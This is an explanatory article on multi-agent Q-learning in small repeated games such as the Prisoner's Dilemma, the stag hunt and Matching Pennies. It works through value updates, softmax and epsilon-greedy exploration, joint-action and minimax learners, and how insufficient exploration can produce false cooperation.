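# Multi-agent Q-learning: how learners in games balance exploration and exploitation

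## Games, learners and the problem they face

Multi-agent Q-learning is a model of several agents that play a game together repeatedly and learn from the rewards they receive. Each agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each of its actions, called the action value or Q-value. It mostly picks actions with high Q-values and occasionally tries the others. The agents may be trading programs or robots, which are among the applications reviewed in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015). They may also represent animals. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) cites experiments in which monkeys playing a competitive game chose much as a Q-learner would.

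The model is hard to analyse because the reward of an action depends on what the other agents do, and they are learning too. An agent's estimate of a reward that was right a hundred rounds ago may be wrong now, possibly because the agent acted on it and the others adapted.

### Strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that determines each agent's reward for every combination of actions. For two agents, the rule fits in a table called the payoff matrix, with one agent's actions as rows and the other's as columns. Both agents choose at the same time, and each then receives its reward. In a repeated game, the same agents play the game many times.

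An agent's strategy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions (many machine-learning papers say "policy"). A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action and a mixed strategy spreads it over several. Write x_i for the probability that an agent gives to its action i, y_j for the probability that the other agent gives to action j, and a_ij for the agent's reward when i meets j. The expected reward of action i is then

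r_i = Σ_j a_ij y_j,

the average of the rewards in row i, weighted by how often the other agent makes each of them come up. If an action pays 6 against one choice and 0 against another, and the other agent splits its choices evenly, the expected reward is 3. The agent's own probabilities do not enter r_i. They matter only for what it earns overall, which is Σ_i x_i r_i.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The expected reward of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected rewards of its actions, so it can't exceed the best of them. To test for equilibrium, it is therefore enough to check whether any agent would gain by switching to a single action. The actions that an agent mixes in equilibrium must all have the same expected reward, because if one had a lower reward, the agent would gain by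 dropping it. This condition is the usual tool for finding mixed equilibria.

When a game is repeated, agents that remember earlier rounds can respond to them, for instance by punishing a defection. These responses create equilibria that the single-round game does not have. The simplest Q-learners keep only their action values from one round to the next, so the equilibria of the single-round game are the natural benchmark for them.

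### Four games

Four small games appear often in this literature. The table lists an agent's own reward. For Matching Pennies, it lists the reward of the agent that wins when the coins match. The other agent gets 0 when this agent gets 1, and 1 when this agent gets 0.

| Game | Own action | Own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 3 if the other cooperates, 0 if it defects |
| | Defect | 5 if the other cooperates, 1 if it defects |
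| Matching Pennies | Heads | 1 against heads, 0 against tails |
| | Tails | 0 against heads, 1 against tails |
| Stag hunt | Stag | 6 if the other hunts stag, 0 if it hunts hare |
| | Hare | 3 if the other hunts stag, 2 if it hunts hare |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Any | 1 for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other agent cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns 3y and defecting earns 5y + (1 − y) = 1 + 4y. Defecting earns 1 + y more whatever the other agent does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Each then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. The payoffs vary from paper to paper. Kianercy and Galstyan give 4 to an agent that defects alone and 2 to each agent when both defect, which does not change the equilibrium.

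Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever sides the agents show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. If the mismatching agent plays heads with probability y, the matching agent expects to earn y from heads and 1 − y from tails, which are equal only at y = 1/2. The same calculation with the roles exchanged gives 1/2 for the matching agent's probability of heads. In equilibrium, each agent therefore plays heads half the time and expects a reward of 1/2. The two rewards always add up to 1, but researchers treat the game as zero-sum because subtracting 1/2 from each reward makes the total 0 without changing how the actions compare.

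The stag hunt is a game about trust, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability y, hunting stag earns 6y on average and hunting hare earns 3y + 2(1 − y) = 2 + y. These are equal at y = 2/5. Stag is the better choice above 2/5, and hare is better below it. The game has three equilibria: both hunt stag and get 6 each, both hunt hare and get 2 each, or both hunt stag with probability 2/5 and expect 2.4 each.

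That 2/5 is specific to these payoffs. In the version that Bloembergen and colleagues use, two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 1, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. An agent in that game needs to expect its partner to hunt stag at least two-thirds of the time before doing the same. Findings about the stag hunt can therefore depend on the payoffs the researchers chose.

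In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can consistently defeat any fixed choice, as Littman (1994) points out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The only equilibrium is for both agents to play each action with probability 1/3. If an agent plays the three actions with probabilities y_rock, y_paper and y_scissors, its opponent's expected rewards for rock, paper and scissors are y_scissors − y_paper, y_rock − y_scissors and y_paper − y_rock, which sum to zero. If the probabilities are uneven, these rewards are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the opponent can win on average. This can't be an equilibrium, because the losing agent could guarantee itself an average reward of zero by playing each action with probability 1/3. Sato and Crutchfield (2003), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, also give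 ties a reward between −1 and 1, and playing each action with probability 1/3 remains an equilibrium.

In a mixed equilibrium, a learner earns the same average reward from every action it uses, so its rewards give it no reason to keep playing those actions in the equilibrium proportions. In Matching Pennies, for example, a player whose opponent tosses a fair coin could show heads every time without lowering its average reward, until the opponent noticed and responded.

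### One agent and two slot machines

A Nash equilibrium is a condition on strategies that does not specify how agents come to play them. Classical game theory assumes that players know the payoff matrix. The learners that Sato and Crutchfield study have no information except the rewards they receive, not even that they are in a game.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards alone. The agent acts, receives a number, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high numbers. For example, an agent might face two slot machines, without knowing that the left one pays 1 on 50% of plays and the right one pays 1 on 60%. It tries each once and uses each machine's average payout so far as its estimate. There is a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) that the left machine pays and the right one does not, which makes the estimates 1 for the left and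 0 for the right. An agent that always plays the machine with the higher estimate will then play the left one forever, earning on average 0.1 less per play than it would on the right. The left machine's estimate falls towards 0.5 but never reaches zero, and the right machine's estimate stays at zero because the agent never plays it again.

The agent can avoid getting stuck by continuing to try the machine that looks worse, but this also loses reward. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation dilemma. Exploiting means acting on current estimates, and exploring means giving up some expected reward now to improve them. One simple compromise is epsilon-greedy selection, which takes the highest-valued action except for a small fixed share of random choices. With a share of 10%, an agent that has worked out which machine is better still plays the worse one 5% of the time. It loses half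 a unit of reward per hundred plays, compared with ten for the agent stuck on the left machine. Softmax selection, the rule behind most of the mathematics in this field, instead makes the frequency of each action depend on its value. Since the machines' odds never change, the agent can gradually explore less as its estimates become more reliable.

### What a second learner changes

In the stag hunt, an agent chooses between stag and hare as it would between two slot machines, except that another learner's choices determine the odds. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, call a repeated game of this kind a "distributed bandit problem", after the one-armed bandit, an old name for the slot machine.

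While the partner hunts stag in one round out of five, stag is worth 1.2 on average and hare 2.2. If the partner starts hunting stag in three rounds out of five, stag is worth 3.6 and hare 2.6, so stag becomes the better choice. A real slot machine's payouts could also drift, and a learner could cope by giving more weight to recent plays. But here the learner helps cause the change, because the partner changes its habits in response to its own rewards, which depend on how often the agent hunts stag.

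Exploring at the slot machines affects only the explorer's own rewards, but in a game, one agent's exploration also changes the rewards the other agent learns from. Suppose two agents have settled on stag and one of them starts trying hare in 30% of its rounds. For its partner, the value of stag falls from 6 to 4.2 and the value of hare from 3 to 2.7, so stag's advantage halves from 3 to 1.5.

Claus and Boutilier constructed a game in which this effect decides the outcome. Two agents have three actions each and always receive the same reward. They get 10 if both play their first action or both play their third, 2 if both play their second, a penalty if one plays first and the other third, and nothing otherwise. With a penalty of −100, the first and third actions each average (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 against a partner that is still choosing at random, while the second averages 2/3. Both agents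 therefore learn to avoid the first and third actions, and they almost certainly end up with 2 instead of 10. The closer the penalty is to zero, the more often they find one of the outcomes worth 10. Neither agent clearly made a mistake, since each correctly learned what its actions earn against a partner that is exploring, and by the time the exploring died down neither had a reason to return to the actions it had abandoned.

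### From an algorithm to equations

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning for a single agent in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the action values converge to the correct ones if the agent keeps trying every action and its average rewards depend only on its own action and the state of its world. Other learners break the second condition, but researchers ran the algorithm with several agents anyway. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents that learned alone with agents that shared what they had seen. In 1994 Littman adopted Markov games from game theory. These games have many states, and everyone's actions jointly determine the rewards and the next state. He also proposed a variant of Q-learning that prepares for the worst opponent. In a small simulated soccer game, the policies from ordinary Q-learning won none of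 their games against challengers trained specifically to beat them, while those from his variant won 35% and 37.5%. In 1998 Claus and Boutilier introduced a distinction that the field still uses, between joint-action learners, which track what the others do, and independent learners, which update values for their own actions from their own rewards and ignore everyone else. In economics, Börgers and Sarin had proved in 1997 that a simpler learning rule, in the limit of very small steps, follows the replicator equations, which biologists use to describe how the shares of competing types in a population change. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, extended this link to learners with action values. They derived equations for Q-learning in games and matched exploitation to natural selection and exploration to mutation. The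 same year, Sato and Crutchfield derived equations of the same form from learners with action values whose memory of past rewards fades.

With these equations, researchers could analyze mathematically what they had mostly observed in simulations. They could study whether the learners settle or keep changing their strategies, and whether those that settle do so at a Nash equilibrium. They could also study how the amount of exploration affects whether and where the learners settle.

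## How an action's value is updated when others affect the reward

The equations start from an update that each agent makes after every round. The agent has just played action i and received a reward r. It changes the value of that action to

Q_i ← Q_i + α(r − Q_i)

and leaves the values of its other actions alone. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old Q_i. The difference r − Q_i is the amount by which the reward exceeded the agent's estimate or fell short of it. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that gap that the agent closes. With α = 0.1, an agent that valued an action at 2 and then receives 5 for it raises the value to 2.3. In the next round it chooses again, with a rule such as softmax selection that favours higher values.

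### How old rewards fade

The same update can be written as Q_i ← (1 − α)Q_i + αr. A new reward enters with weight α, and each later play of the action multiplies that weight by 1 − α. If the first n plays of action i bring the rewards R_1, R_2, …, R_n, its value is

Q_i = α[R_n + (1 − α)R_{n−1} + (1 − α)²R_{n−2} + … + (1 − α)^{n−1}R_1] + (1 − α)^n × (starting value).

The weights add up to 1, so the value is an average of the starting value and past rewards, with newer rewards counting more than older ones. At α = 0.01, the weight of a reward halves after about 69 further plays of the action, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. At α = 0.1, it halves after about 7 plays.

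The 69 plays are all of that one action, so if an agent chooses it in only 5% of rounds, they take about 1,400 rounds. The agent may therefore value a rarely chosen action using much older rewards than it uses for its favourite. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, derive a continuous-time version in which a reward received s units of time ago has a weight proportional to e^(−αs). Their agents update the value of every action at every step, including actions they did not choose, so old rewards lose weight at the same rate for all actions.

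A small α reduces the effect of luck on an action's value, but it also slows the response to change. For the slot machine that pays 1 on 60% of plays, an agent's value still fluctuates around 0.6 after many plays, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 at α = 0.1 and 0.035 at α = 0.01. The other machine pays only 0.1 less on average, so an agent with α = 0.1 will often rank the two wrongly.

A single agent can avoid this trade-off by lowering α as it learns. If it uses α = 1/n at the nth play, the value is the plain average of all rewards so far, and luck averages out. In a game, this average gives rewards earned against partners who have since changed their behaviour as much weight as recent ones. Claus and Boutilier, who let α fall, point out that agents that take longer to leave a poor combination of actions have a lower learning rate by then and need more experience to correct their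 early estimates. Leonardos and colleagues keep α constant, as do Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*.

### What the value is an estimate of

Against one other agent, the expected reward of action i is r_i = Σ_j a_ij y_j. With more agents, the sum runs over every combination of their actions. If two others choose independently, with probabilities y_j and z_k, it becomes

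r_i = Σ_j Σ_k a_ijk y_j z_k,

where a_ijk is the reward when the three agents play i, j and k. While the others keep their strategies fixed, a play of action i changes Q_i by α(r_i − Q_i) on average, so the value drifts towards r_i and then fluctuates around it. When the others change their strategies, r_i moves and Q_i follows with a delay.

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has long faced a partner that cooperates 80% of the time. Defecting has an expected reward of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the agent's estimate is close to that. If the partner starts cooperating only 20% of the time, the expected reward falls to 1.8. With α = 0.1, the agent still values defecting at about 3 after doing it seven more times. An action's value reflects how the partner behaved when the agent took that action, which may differ from how the partner behaves now.

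Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, object to using single-agent Q-learning in games on the grounds that a value attached only to the agent's own action wrongly treats the reward as independent of what the others do. This criticism is fair if the agent takes its values to be permanent. But a running average of recent rewards is still informative if the others change slowly compared with the agent's memory. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) similarly defends Q-learning, granting that the moving target makes learning difficult but noting that the method has worked in other changing environments.

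### Four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two agents with α = 0.1 start with all their values at zero. The choices below are one possible sequence while both are exploring. Each pair gives an agent's value for cooperating, then its value for defecting.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Rewards | Agent 1's values | Agent 2's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0 |
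| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.27, 0 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 | 0.3, 0.55 | 0.27, 0.1 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 | 0.3, 0.595 | 0.27, 0.19 |

In round 2, for example, agent 2 cooperates and gets a reward of 0, so its value for cooperating becomes 0.3 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.27. All the values are far below the actual rewards because the starting value of zero still has most of the weight, 81% after two plays of an action.

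After round 4, agent 2 has a higher value estimate for cooperating than for defecting, although defecting earns more whatever agent 1 does. Its two cooperations earned 3 and 0, and its two defections earned 1 each. Agent 1 cooperated only in round 1, when agent 2 also cooperated, so agent 2 defected only in rounds when agent 1 did too. Agent 2 compares these rewards as if agent 1 had acted the same way in every round.

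Agent 1's value for cooperating has been 0.3 since the first round. If agent 1 defects for the next hundred rounds, that value will stay at 0.3, whether agent 2 cooperates in all of those rounds or in none. Agent 1 can correct the value only by cooperating again, and each attempt moves it only a tenth of the way toward the reward received. Such outdated values have lasting effects on how the agents play.

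### The discount factor in a game with one state

Watkins designed Q-learning for worlds with many states, in which an action brings a reward and also moves the agent to a state where further rewards may be easier or harder to get. The full update adds a term for those later rewards:

Q_i ← Q_i + α(r + γ max_j Q_j − Q_i).

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and max_j Q_j is the highest action value in the state the agent reaches. If a repeated game has only one state, the agent always returns to it, so the maximum is the highest of the agent's current action values.

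One can read γ as the probability that the game continues after the current round. Littman used this reading in his soccer experiment, where he trained the players with γ = 0.9 and then tested them in matches where each step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw. Goll and colleagues interpret γ as an agent's belief about the chance of another round, since their agents do not know when play will stop.

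Against a partner that always defects, with γ = 0.9, the value of defecting settles where Q = 1 + 0.9Q, so Q = 10. This is the reward of 1 per round times the ten rounds the agent expects to play. The value of cooperating settles at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, if the agent keeps trying it. With γ = 0, the two values would be 1 and 0, so the difference is 1 in both cases. The settled values of any two actions differ by r_i − r_j, whatever γ is. A high γ doesn't give the agent a reason to cooperate now so that its partner will cooperate later, because the agent adds the same future term after either action.

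This is a good argument for leaving out the γ term. Goll and colleagues report that some researchers do so by defining the game to end after each round, which amounts to setting γ to zero. Others, including Goll and colleagues, keep the term because they want to study the algorithm in its original form.

The choice matters more than one would expect from the settled values, because the agent adds the future term only to the action it has just played. Suppose the agent in the example starts with both values at zero and defects every time. Its value for defecting climbs towards 10 while its value for cooperating stays at 0, so the gap approaches 10 instead of 1. The climb is also slow, because each play closes only a share α(1 − γ) of the remaining distance to 10. When α = 0.1, that share is 0.01, so halving the distance takes about 69 plays rather than 7.

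### Learners that observe more

An independent learner needs to observe only its own action and reward, while other methods use more information. Claus and Boutilier consider independent learning appropriate when an agent doesn't know that others exist, can't identify their actions, or has no reason to think they are acting strategically.

| Learner | What it stores | What it must observe or know |
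|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learner | A value for each of its own actions | Its own rewards |
| Fictitious play | Counts of the others' past actions | The others' actions and its own payoff matrix |
| Joint-action learner | A value for each combination of everyone's actions, plus the counts | The others' actions and its own rewards |
| Minimax-Q | A value for each combination of the two players' actions | The opponent's action and its own rewards |
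| Nash-Q | A table of such values for every agent | Everyone's actions and rewards |

In fictitious play, an agent treats the frequencies of another agent's past actions as that agent's current strategy, and plays the best response to it. This belief about its opponent lets it calculate the expected reward of every action, including those it has never tried. In the four rounds above, agent 2 saw one cooperation and three defections. With fictitious play, it would put the chance of cooperation at 1/4 and calculate an expected reward of 0.75 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. It would already prefer to defect, while the Q-learner in the same position prefers to cooperate. One disadvantage of fictitious play is that the agent has to know the payoffs. Another is that old observations count as much as recent ones, so beliefs based on a long history change slowly. Claus and Boutilier found in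 early experiments that basing beliefs only on recent play helped considerably.

Their joint-action learners combine such beliefs with Q-learning. The agent learns a value Q_ij for each pair of its own action i and its partner's action j. It then values action i at Σ_j Q_ij p_j, where p_j is the observed frequency of j. In a one-state game with γ = 0, Q_ij estimates the payoff a_ij. This payoff stays the same when the partner's behavior changes, so the agent only has to update its beliefs p_j.

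Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials of a game in which two agents get 10 for choosing matching actions and nothing otherwise. Despite their extra information, joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat more often than independent learners after the same number of rounds. This is because the weighted sum Σ_j Q_ij p_j is close to the average reward that an independent learner records directly, and both kinds of agent used softmax selection on these values to choose their actions.

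Joint-action learners did much better when they rated each action by the best reward it could bring, weighted by the chance that the partner would play the matching action. Claus and Boutilier tested this method in their three-action game, this time with a milder penalty of −10. The agents reached an outcome worth 10 every time, whereas with ordinary softmax selection they sometimes settled on one worth 2. An independent learner can't use this method because it doesn't record which partner action led to which reward.

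The table of joint values also grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10 combinations, almost ten million, while an independent learner stores five values. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives this growth as a reason for continued interest in independent learners.

### Learners that solve a game at each step

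In minimax-Q, Littman's method for two-player zero-sum games, the agent also stores a value for each pair of actions, but it keeps no beliefs about its opponent. After each update, it finds the mixed strategy with the highest worst-case expected value. Suppose its estimates in Matching Pennies are 0.8 for matching on heads, 0.4 for matching on tails, and 0 for a mismatch. If it plays heads with probability p, it expects 0.8p against heads and 0.4(1 − p) against tails. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, which guarantees about 0.27 by the current estimates. As the estimates approach the true payoff of 1 for either match, p approaches 1/2. With more actions, the agent has to solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, and Littman acknowledged that doing this at every step takes a lot of computation. When the game has several states, the guaranteed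 value of the next state replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update.

The agent gains protection against any opponent but does not exploit weak ones. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that it plays the equilibrium strategy even against an opponent it could beat more heavily. In Littman's soccer tests, every policy won over 99% of its games against a random player. But the ordinary Q-learner that had trained against that player finished 11,300 games in 100,000 steps, while the two minimax-Q policies finished 6,500 and 7,200. Against a hand-written opponent, the minimax-Q policies won 48% and 54% of their games. The two Q-learning policies won 26% and 76%, and Littman attributed the higher figure to luck, because that policy happened to have a perfect defence against this opponent.

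*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) extended the approach to games in which the agents' interests are only partly opposed. A Nash-Q learner estimates every agent's joint-action values, treats them as the payoff matrices of a game, and uses its own reward in a Nash equilibrium of that game as the value of the next state. However, a game can have several equilibria. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium reward could be 6, 2 or 2.4, and if two agents pick different equilibria, they learn values for futures that can't both happen. Hu and Wellman proved convergence under strict conditions on every game the agents encounter while learning. In their experiments, by Rawat's account, Nash-Q converged in all trials of a game with one set of equilibrium values, but in only 68–90% of trials of a game with three. Shoham and colleagues object that if the agents need outside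 help to agree on an equilibrium, it is unclear why they should learn to coordinate at all.

In some games, the additional observation and computation bring little benefit. Rawat simulated two firms that repeatedly chose quantities from 0 to 9. The symmetric equilibrium was for each firm to produce 3. Over 20 runs of 50,000 rounds, independent Q-learners averaged 2.95 and Nash-Q learners 2.89. When the firms set prices instead, both kinds of learner settled on the equilibrium price of 4. Both markets have equilibria in pure strategies, so the firms, unlike Littman's soccer players, never needed to randomize.

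## Softmax selection and the temperature

Once an agent has a value for each action, it needs a rule for turning those values into choices. Softmax selection gives action i the probability

x_i = exp(Q_i/T) / Σ_j exp(Q_j/T),

where the sum runs over all of the agent's actions and T, a positive number, is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, so the agent never rules out an action completely. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many papers call the same rule Boltzmann selection.

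With two actions, the sums cancel when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

ln(x_1/x_2) = (Q_1 − Q_2)/T.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of choosing action 1. The values affect it only through their difference, so adding the same amount to both does not change it. For a difference of 1, the temperature has the following effect.

| Temperature | Log-odds | Better action | Worse action |
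|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |

At T = 0.1, the agent plays the worse action about once in 22,000 rounds. At T = 10, it plays the two almost equally often. After the four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, agent 2 valued cooperation at 0.27 and defection at 0.19. It would cooperate in the next round with probability 69% at T = 0.1 and 52% at T = 1. A high temperature therefore also limits how much an agent acts on a mistaken ranking.

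How often an agent plays the best action also depends on the number of actions. If one of ten actions has a value 1 higher than each of the others, an agent with T = 1 plays it 23% of the time, compared with 73% with a single alternative.

### A trade-off between reward and entropy

The exponential may look like an arbitrary choice, but it is the solution to a simple optimization problem. The entropy of a strategy,

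H(x) = −Σ_i x_i ln x_i,

measures how evenly the strategy spreads its probability. It is 0 for a pure strategy and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n actions are equally likely. Suppose an agent wants a high expected value but also wants high entropy, and T is the weight it puts on entropy. It then maximises

Σ_i x_i Q_i + T H(x).

Moving a tiny amount of probability from action j to action i changes the expected value at the rate Q_i − Q_j and the entropy at the rate ln x_j − ln x_i. The whole objective therefore changes at the rate

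(Q_i − T ln x_i) − (Q_j − T ln x_j).

At the maximum, shifting probability between actions cannot help, so Q_i − T ln x_i must equal the same constant c for every action. Solving for the probability gives the softmax rule, x_i = exp((Q_i − c)/T), which is proportional to exp(Q_i/T). The agent never drops an action entirely, because −ln x_i grows without limit as x_i approaches zero, so giving an unused action a small enough probability always raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the expected value.

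Suppose two actions have values of 1 and 0, T = 1, and a strategy's score is its expected value plus its entropy. Always choosing the better action scores 1, choosing each action half the time scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, and softmax scores 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31.

Kianercy and Galstyan point out that the negative of this objective resembles the free energy of a physical system, with reward corresponding to negative energy. At temperature T, such a system occupies its states with the softmax probabilities, which is why the parameter is called the temperature.

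### What the temperature stands for

The derivation doesn't explain why an agent should want entropy, and researchers have interpreted T in at least three ways. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, treat it as deliberate exploration. They argue that it is rational for an agent to pass over its best-looking action because information about the other actions is valuable in itself. Entropy is a crude measure of information, though, because the agent gets the same bonus for trying an action it has played ten thousand times as for one it has played twice.

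Economists more often use the temperature to represent imperfect rationality. The agent makes mistakes, but it makes them less often when they lose more reward. This is the idea behind quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent plays the softmax of its expected rewards against the others. T is then a trait of the player that an experimenter could estimate, and there is no particular reason for it to fall with experience.

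The temperature can also serve as a regulariser, a term added to an objective to keep the solution away from extremes, which here means keeping strategies mixed. Leonardos and Piliouras show that their continuous-time learners behave as if they were playing a modified game whose payoffs include the entropy term. In that game, an agent's regret, meaning the extra payoff it would have received from the best fixed strategy in hindsight, stays below a constant however long the agents play. But this guarantee counts entropy as part of the payoff. If an agent with T = 1 chooses between actions that always give rewards of 1 and 0, it keeps losing 0.27 per round on average in actual reward.

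The mathematics is the same in each case, but whether that 0.27 is a problem depends on the interpretation. It could be exploration that keeps the agent informed, a measure of how badly the agent plays, or something the designer asked for. Only an agent that explores deliberately has an obvious reason to lower T once it has learned enough.

### Temperature is measured in rewards

The exponent Q/T has to be a pure number, so T must be in the same units as Q. If a game's payoffs double and T stays the same, the agent behaves as it would in the original game at half the temperature. For example, when a partner always hunts stag, stag is worth 6 and hare 3. A hunter with T = 1 and accurate Q-values chooses hare 4.7% of the time. Doubling all the payoffs reduces this by a factor of 19, to 0.25%.

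Comparing temperatures across papers is risky because a temperature's effect depends on the size of the payoff differences. Against a partner that always defects, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Goll and colleagues and 2 more in Kianercy and Galstyan's version. With accurate Q-values and T = 1, an agent would cooperate 27% of the time in the first game and 12% in the second. In Matching Pennies, T = 1 with payoffs of 1 or 0 is equivalent to T = 2 with payoffs of 1 or −1.

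### Epsilon-greedy selection and false cooperation

Epsilon-greedy selection doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking of the values. With two actions and a share ε of random choices, the agent plays the higher-valued action with probability 1 − ε/2 and the other with probability ε/2, whatever the size of the gap. The disadvantage is that these probabilities jump when the values cross. At ε = 0.1, an agent that values two actions at 2.01 and 2.00 plays the first 95% of the time. If the two values trade places, it plays the first only 5% of the time. A softmax agent with T = 1 would go from 50.2% to 49.8%. Goll and colleagues give this smoothness as a reason for choosing softmax.

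Epsilon-greedy selection also treats all lower-ranked actions alike. If an epsilon-greedy agent values three actions at 10, 9 and −100, it explores the last two equally often. A softmax agent with the same values and T = 1 plays the second action 27% of the time and practically never plays the third.

The jump can have surprising consequences in games. Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, worked out how two ε-greedy learners behave in every type of two-player, two-action game, in the limit of very small learning steps. In Matching Pennies, the learners approach the mixed equilibrium. They can fail to settle in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where some combination of actions pays both players more than a Nash equilibrium does.

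Wunder and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector receives 4 and the other receives 0. The learners used ε = 0.1 and γ = 0. From some starting values, they cycled irregularly through mutual cooperation, exploitation of one by the other, and retaliation. Their average rewards were about 2.75 and 2.45, although defection is always the better action and each player receives 1 at equilibrium. These averages imply that about 80% of their choices were cooperative. From low starting values, they settled on defection.

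Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, found a simple formula for when this kind of cooperation can appear. They studied the donation game, in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent b, with b greater than c. The game is "one-shot" in the sense that the agents don't condition their choices on earlier rounds, although they play it many times while learning. Defecting always pays c more, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But if two epsilon-greedy learners start with the same, sufficiently optimistic values and learn in small steps, they end up cooperating most of the time whenever

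ε < 1 − √(c/b).

For b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1 − √(1/3), or about 0.42. Geng and colleagues also derive how often cooperation ranks first at this false equilibrium. With exploratory choices included, each learner cooperates at the following rates.

| ε | False equilibrium | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | Does not exist | 25% |

Suppose ε = 0.1 and γ = 0. While both learners rank cooperation first, cooperating earns 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85 on average and defecting earns 2.85. But each learner defects in only 5% of rounds, so the value of defecting rises slowly. When it passes the value of cooperating, both learners switch, because they hold the same values. Defecting now earns only 0.15, and the learners defect in 95% of rounds, so its value drops quickly. The value of cooperating hardly changes, so cooperation soon ranks first again.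 The two values stay nearly equal, at about 1.85, with cooperation ahead 97% of the time.

This is why Geng and colleagues attribute the cooperation to insufficient exploration and the biased estimates that come with it. A learner that tested both actions equally often against the same partner behaviour would find that defecting yields a payoff 1 higher. These learners instead do much of their defecting when the partner also defects, and nearly all of their cooperating when the partner cooperates. With more exploration, they update the two values at more similar rates, and above the threshold the values can't stay equal.

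Identical learners are a strong assumption, but the result seems to hold at least partly without it. Wunder and colleagues simulated this same donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and 1 added to every payoff. Identical learners would have averaged about 2.85 each at the false equilibrium. The simulated learners had different values and never settled, yet they earned only somewhat less.

Softmax selection alone may not prevent the irregular behaviour seen in epsilon-greedy learners. Kianercy and Galstyan find that their equation for softmax learners always leads to a single resting state in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they attribute the irregular behaviour to jumps in the epsilon-greedy choice rule. However, their equation also assumes that agents update all values equally often, so their comparison changes both the choice rule and the updating. Goll and colleagues observed long but temporary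 spells of cooperation among softmax learners that update only the action they play. This suggests that unequal updating is an important part of the explanation, and that a smooth choice rule doesn't remove it.

### Falling temperatures and uncertain estimates

A constant temperature keeps an agent responsive to change, but it also makes the agent keep choosing worse actions after its estimates become accurate. With the two slot machines that pay out on 50% and 60% of plays, an agent with accurate values and T = 0.1 plays the worse machine 27% of the time, so it averages 2.7 fewer payouts per hundred plays than if it always played the better one. An obvious remedy is to lower T as the estimates improve.

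Goll and colleagues hold T constant to make their results easier to interpret. In a game with several equilibria, the temperature schedule can also affect which one the agents reach. Even for a single agent, it isn't clear that cooling helps much in practice. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that falling temperatures have theoretical guarantees, but uses fixed ones in its experiments because earlier tests had found no practical advantage in cooling.

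A deeper problem, identified in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017), is that softmax ignores how uncertain each estimate is. In the paper's example, one machine always pays 0.5, and a better one pays 1 with a probability somewhat above 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Suppose that probability is 0.6, and the agent tries each machine once and then sets T = 1/(4 ln t) in round t. The better machine has a 40% chance of paying nothing on its first play. If it does, the agent estimates its value at 0 and tries it again in round t with probability 1/(1 + t²). This probability shrinks so fast that the agent has a 68% chance of never trying the better machine again. In about 27% of runs, the agent therefore plays the worse machine forever, and its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

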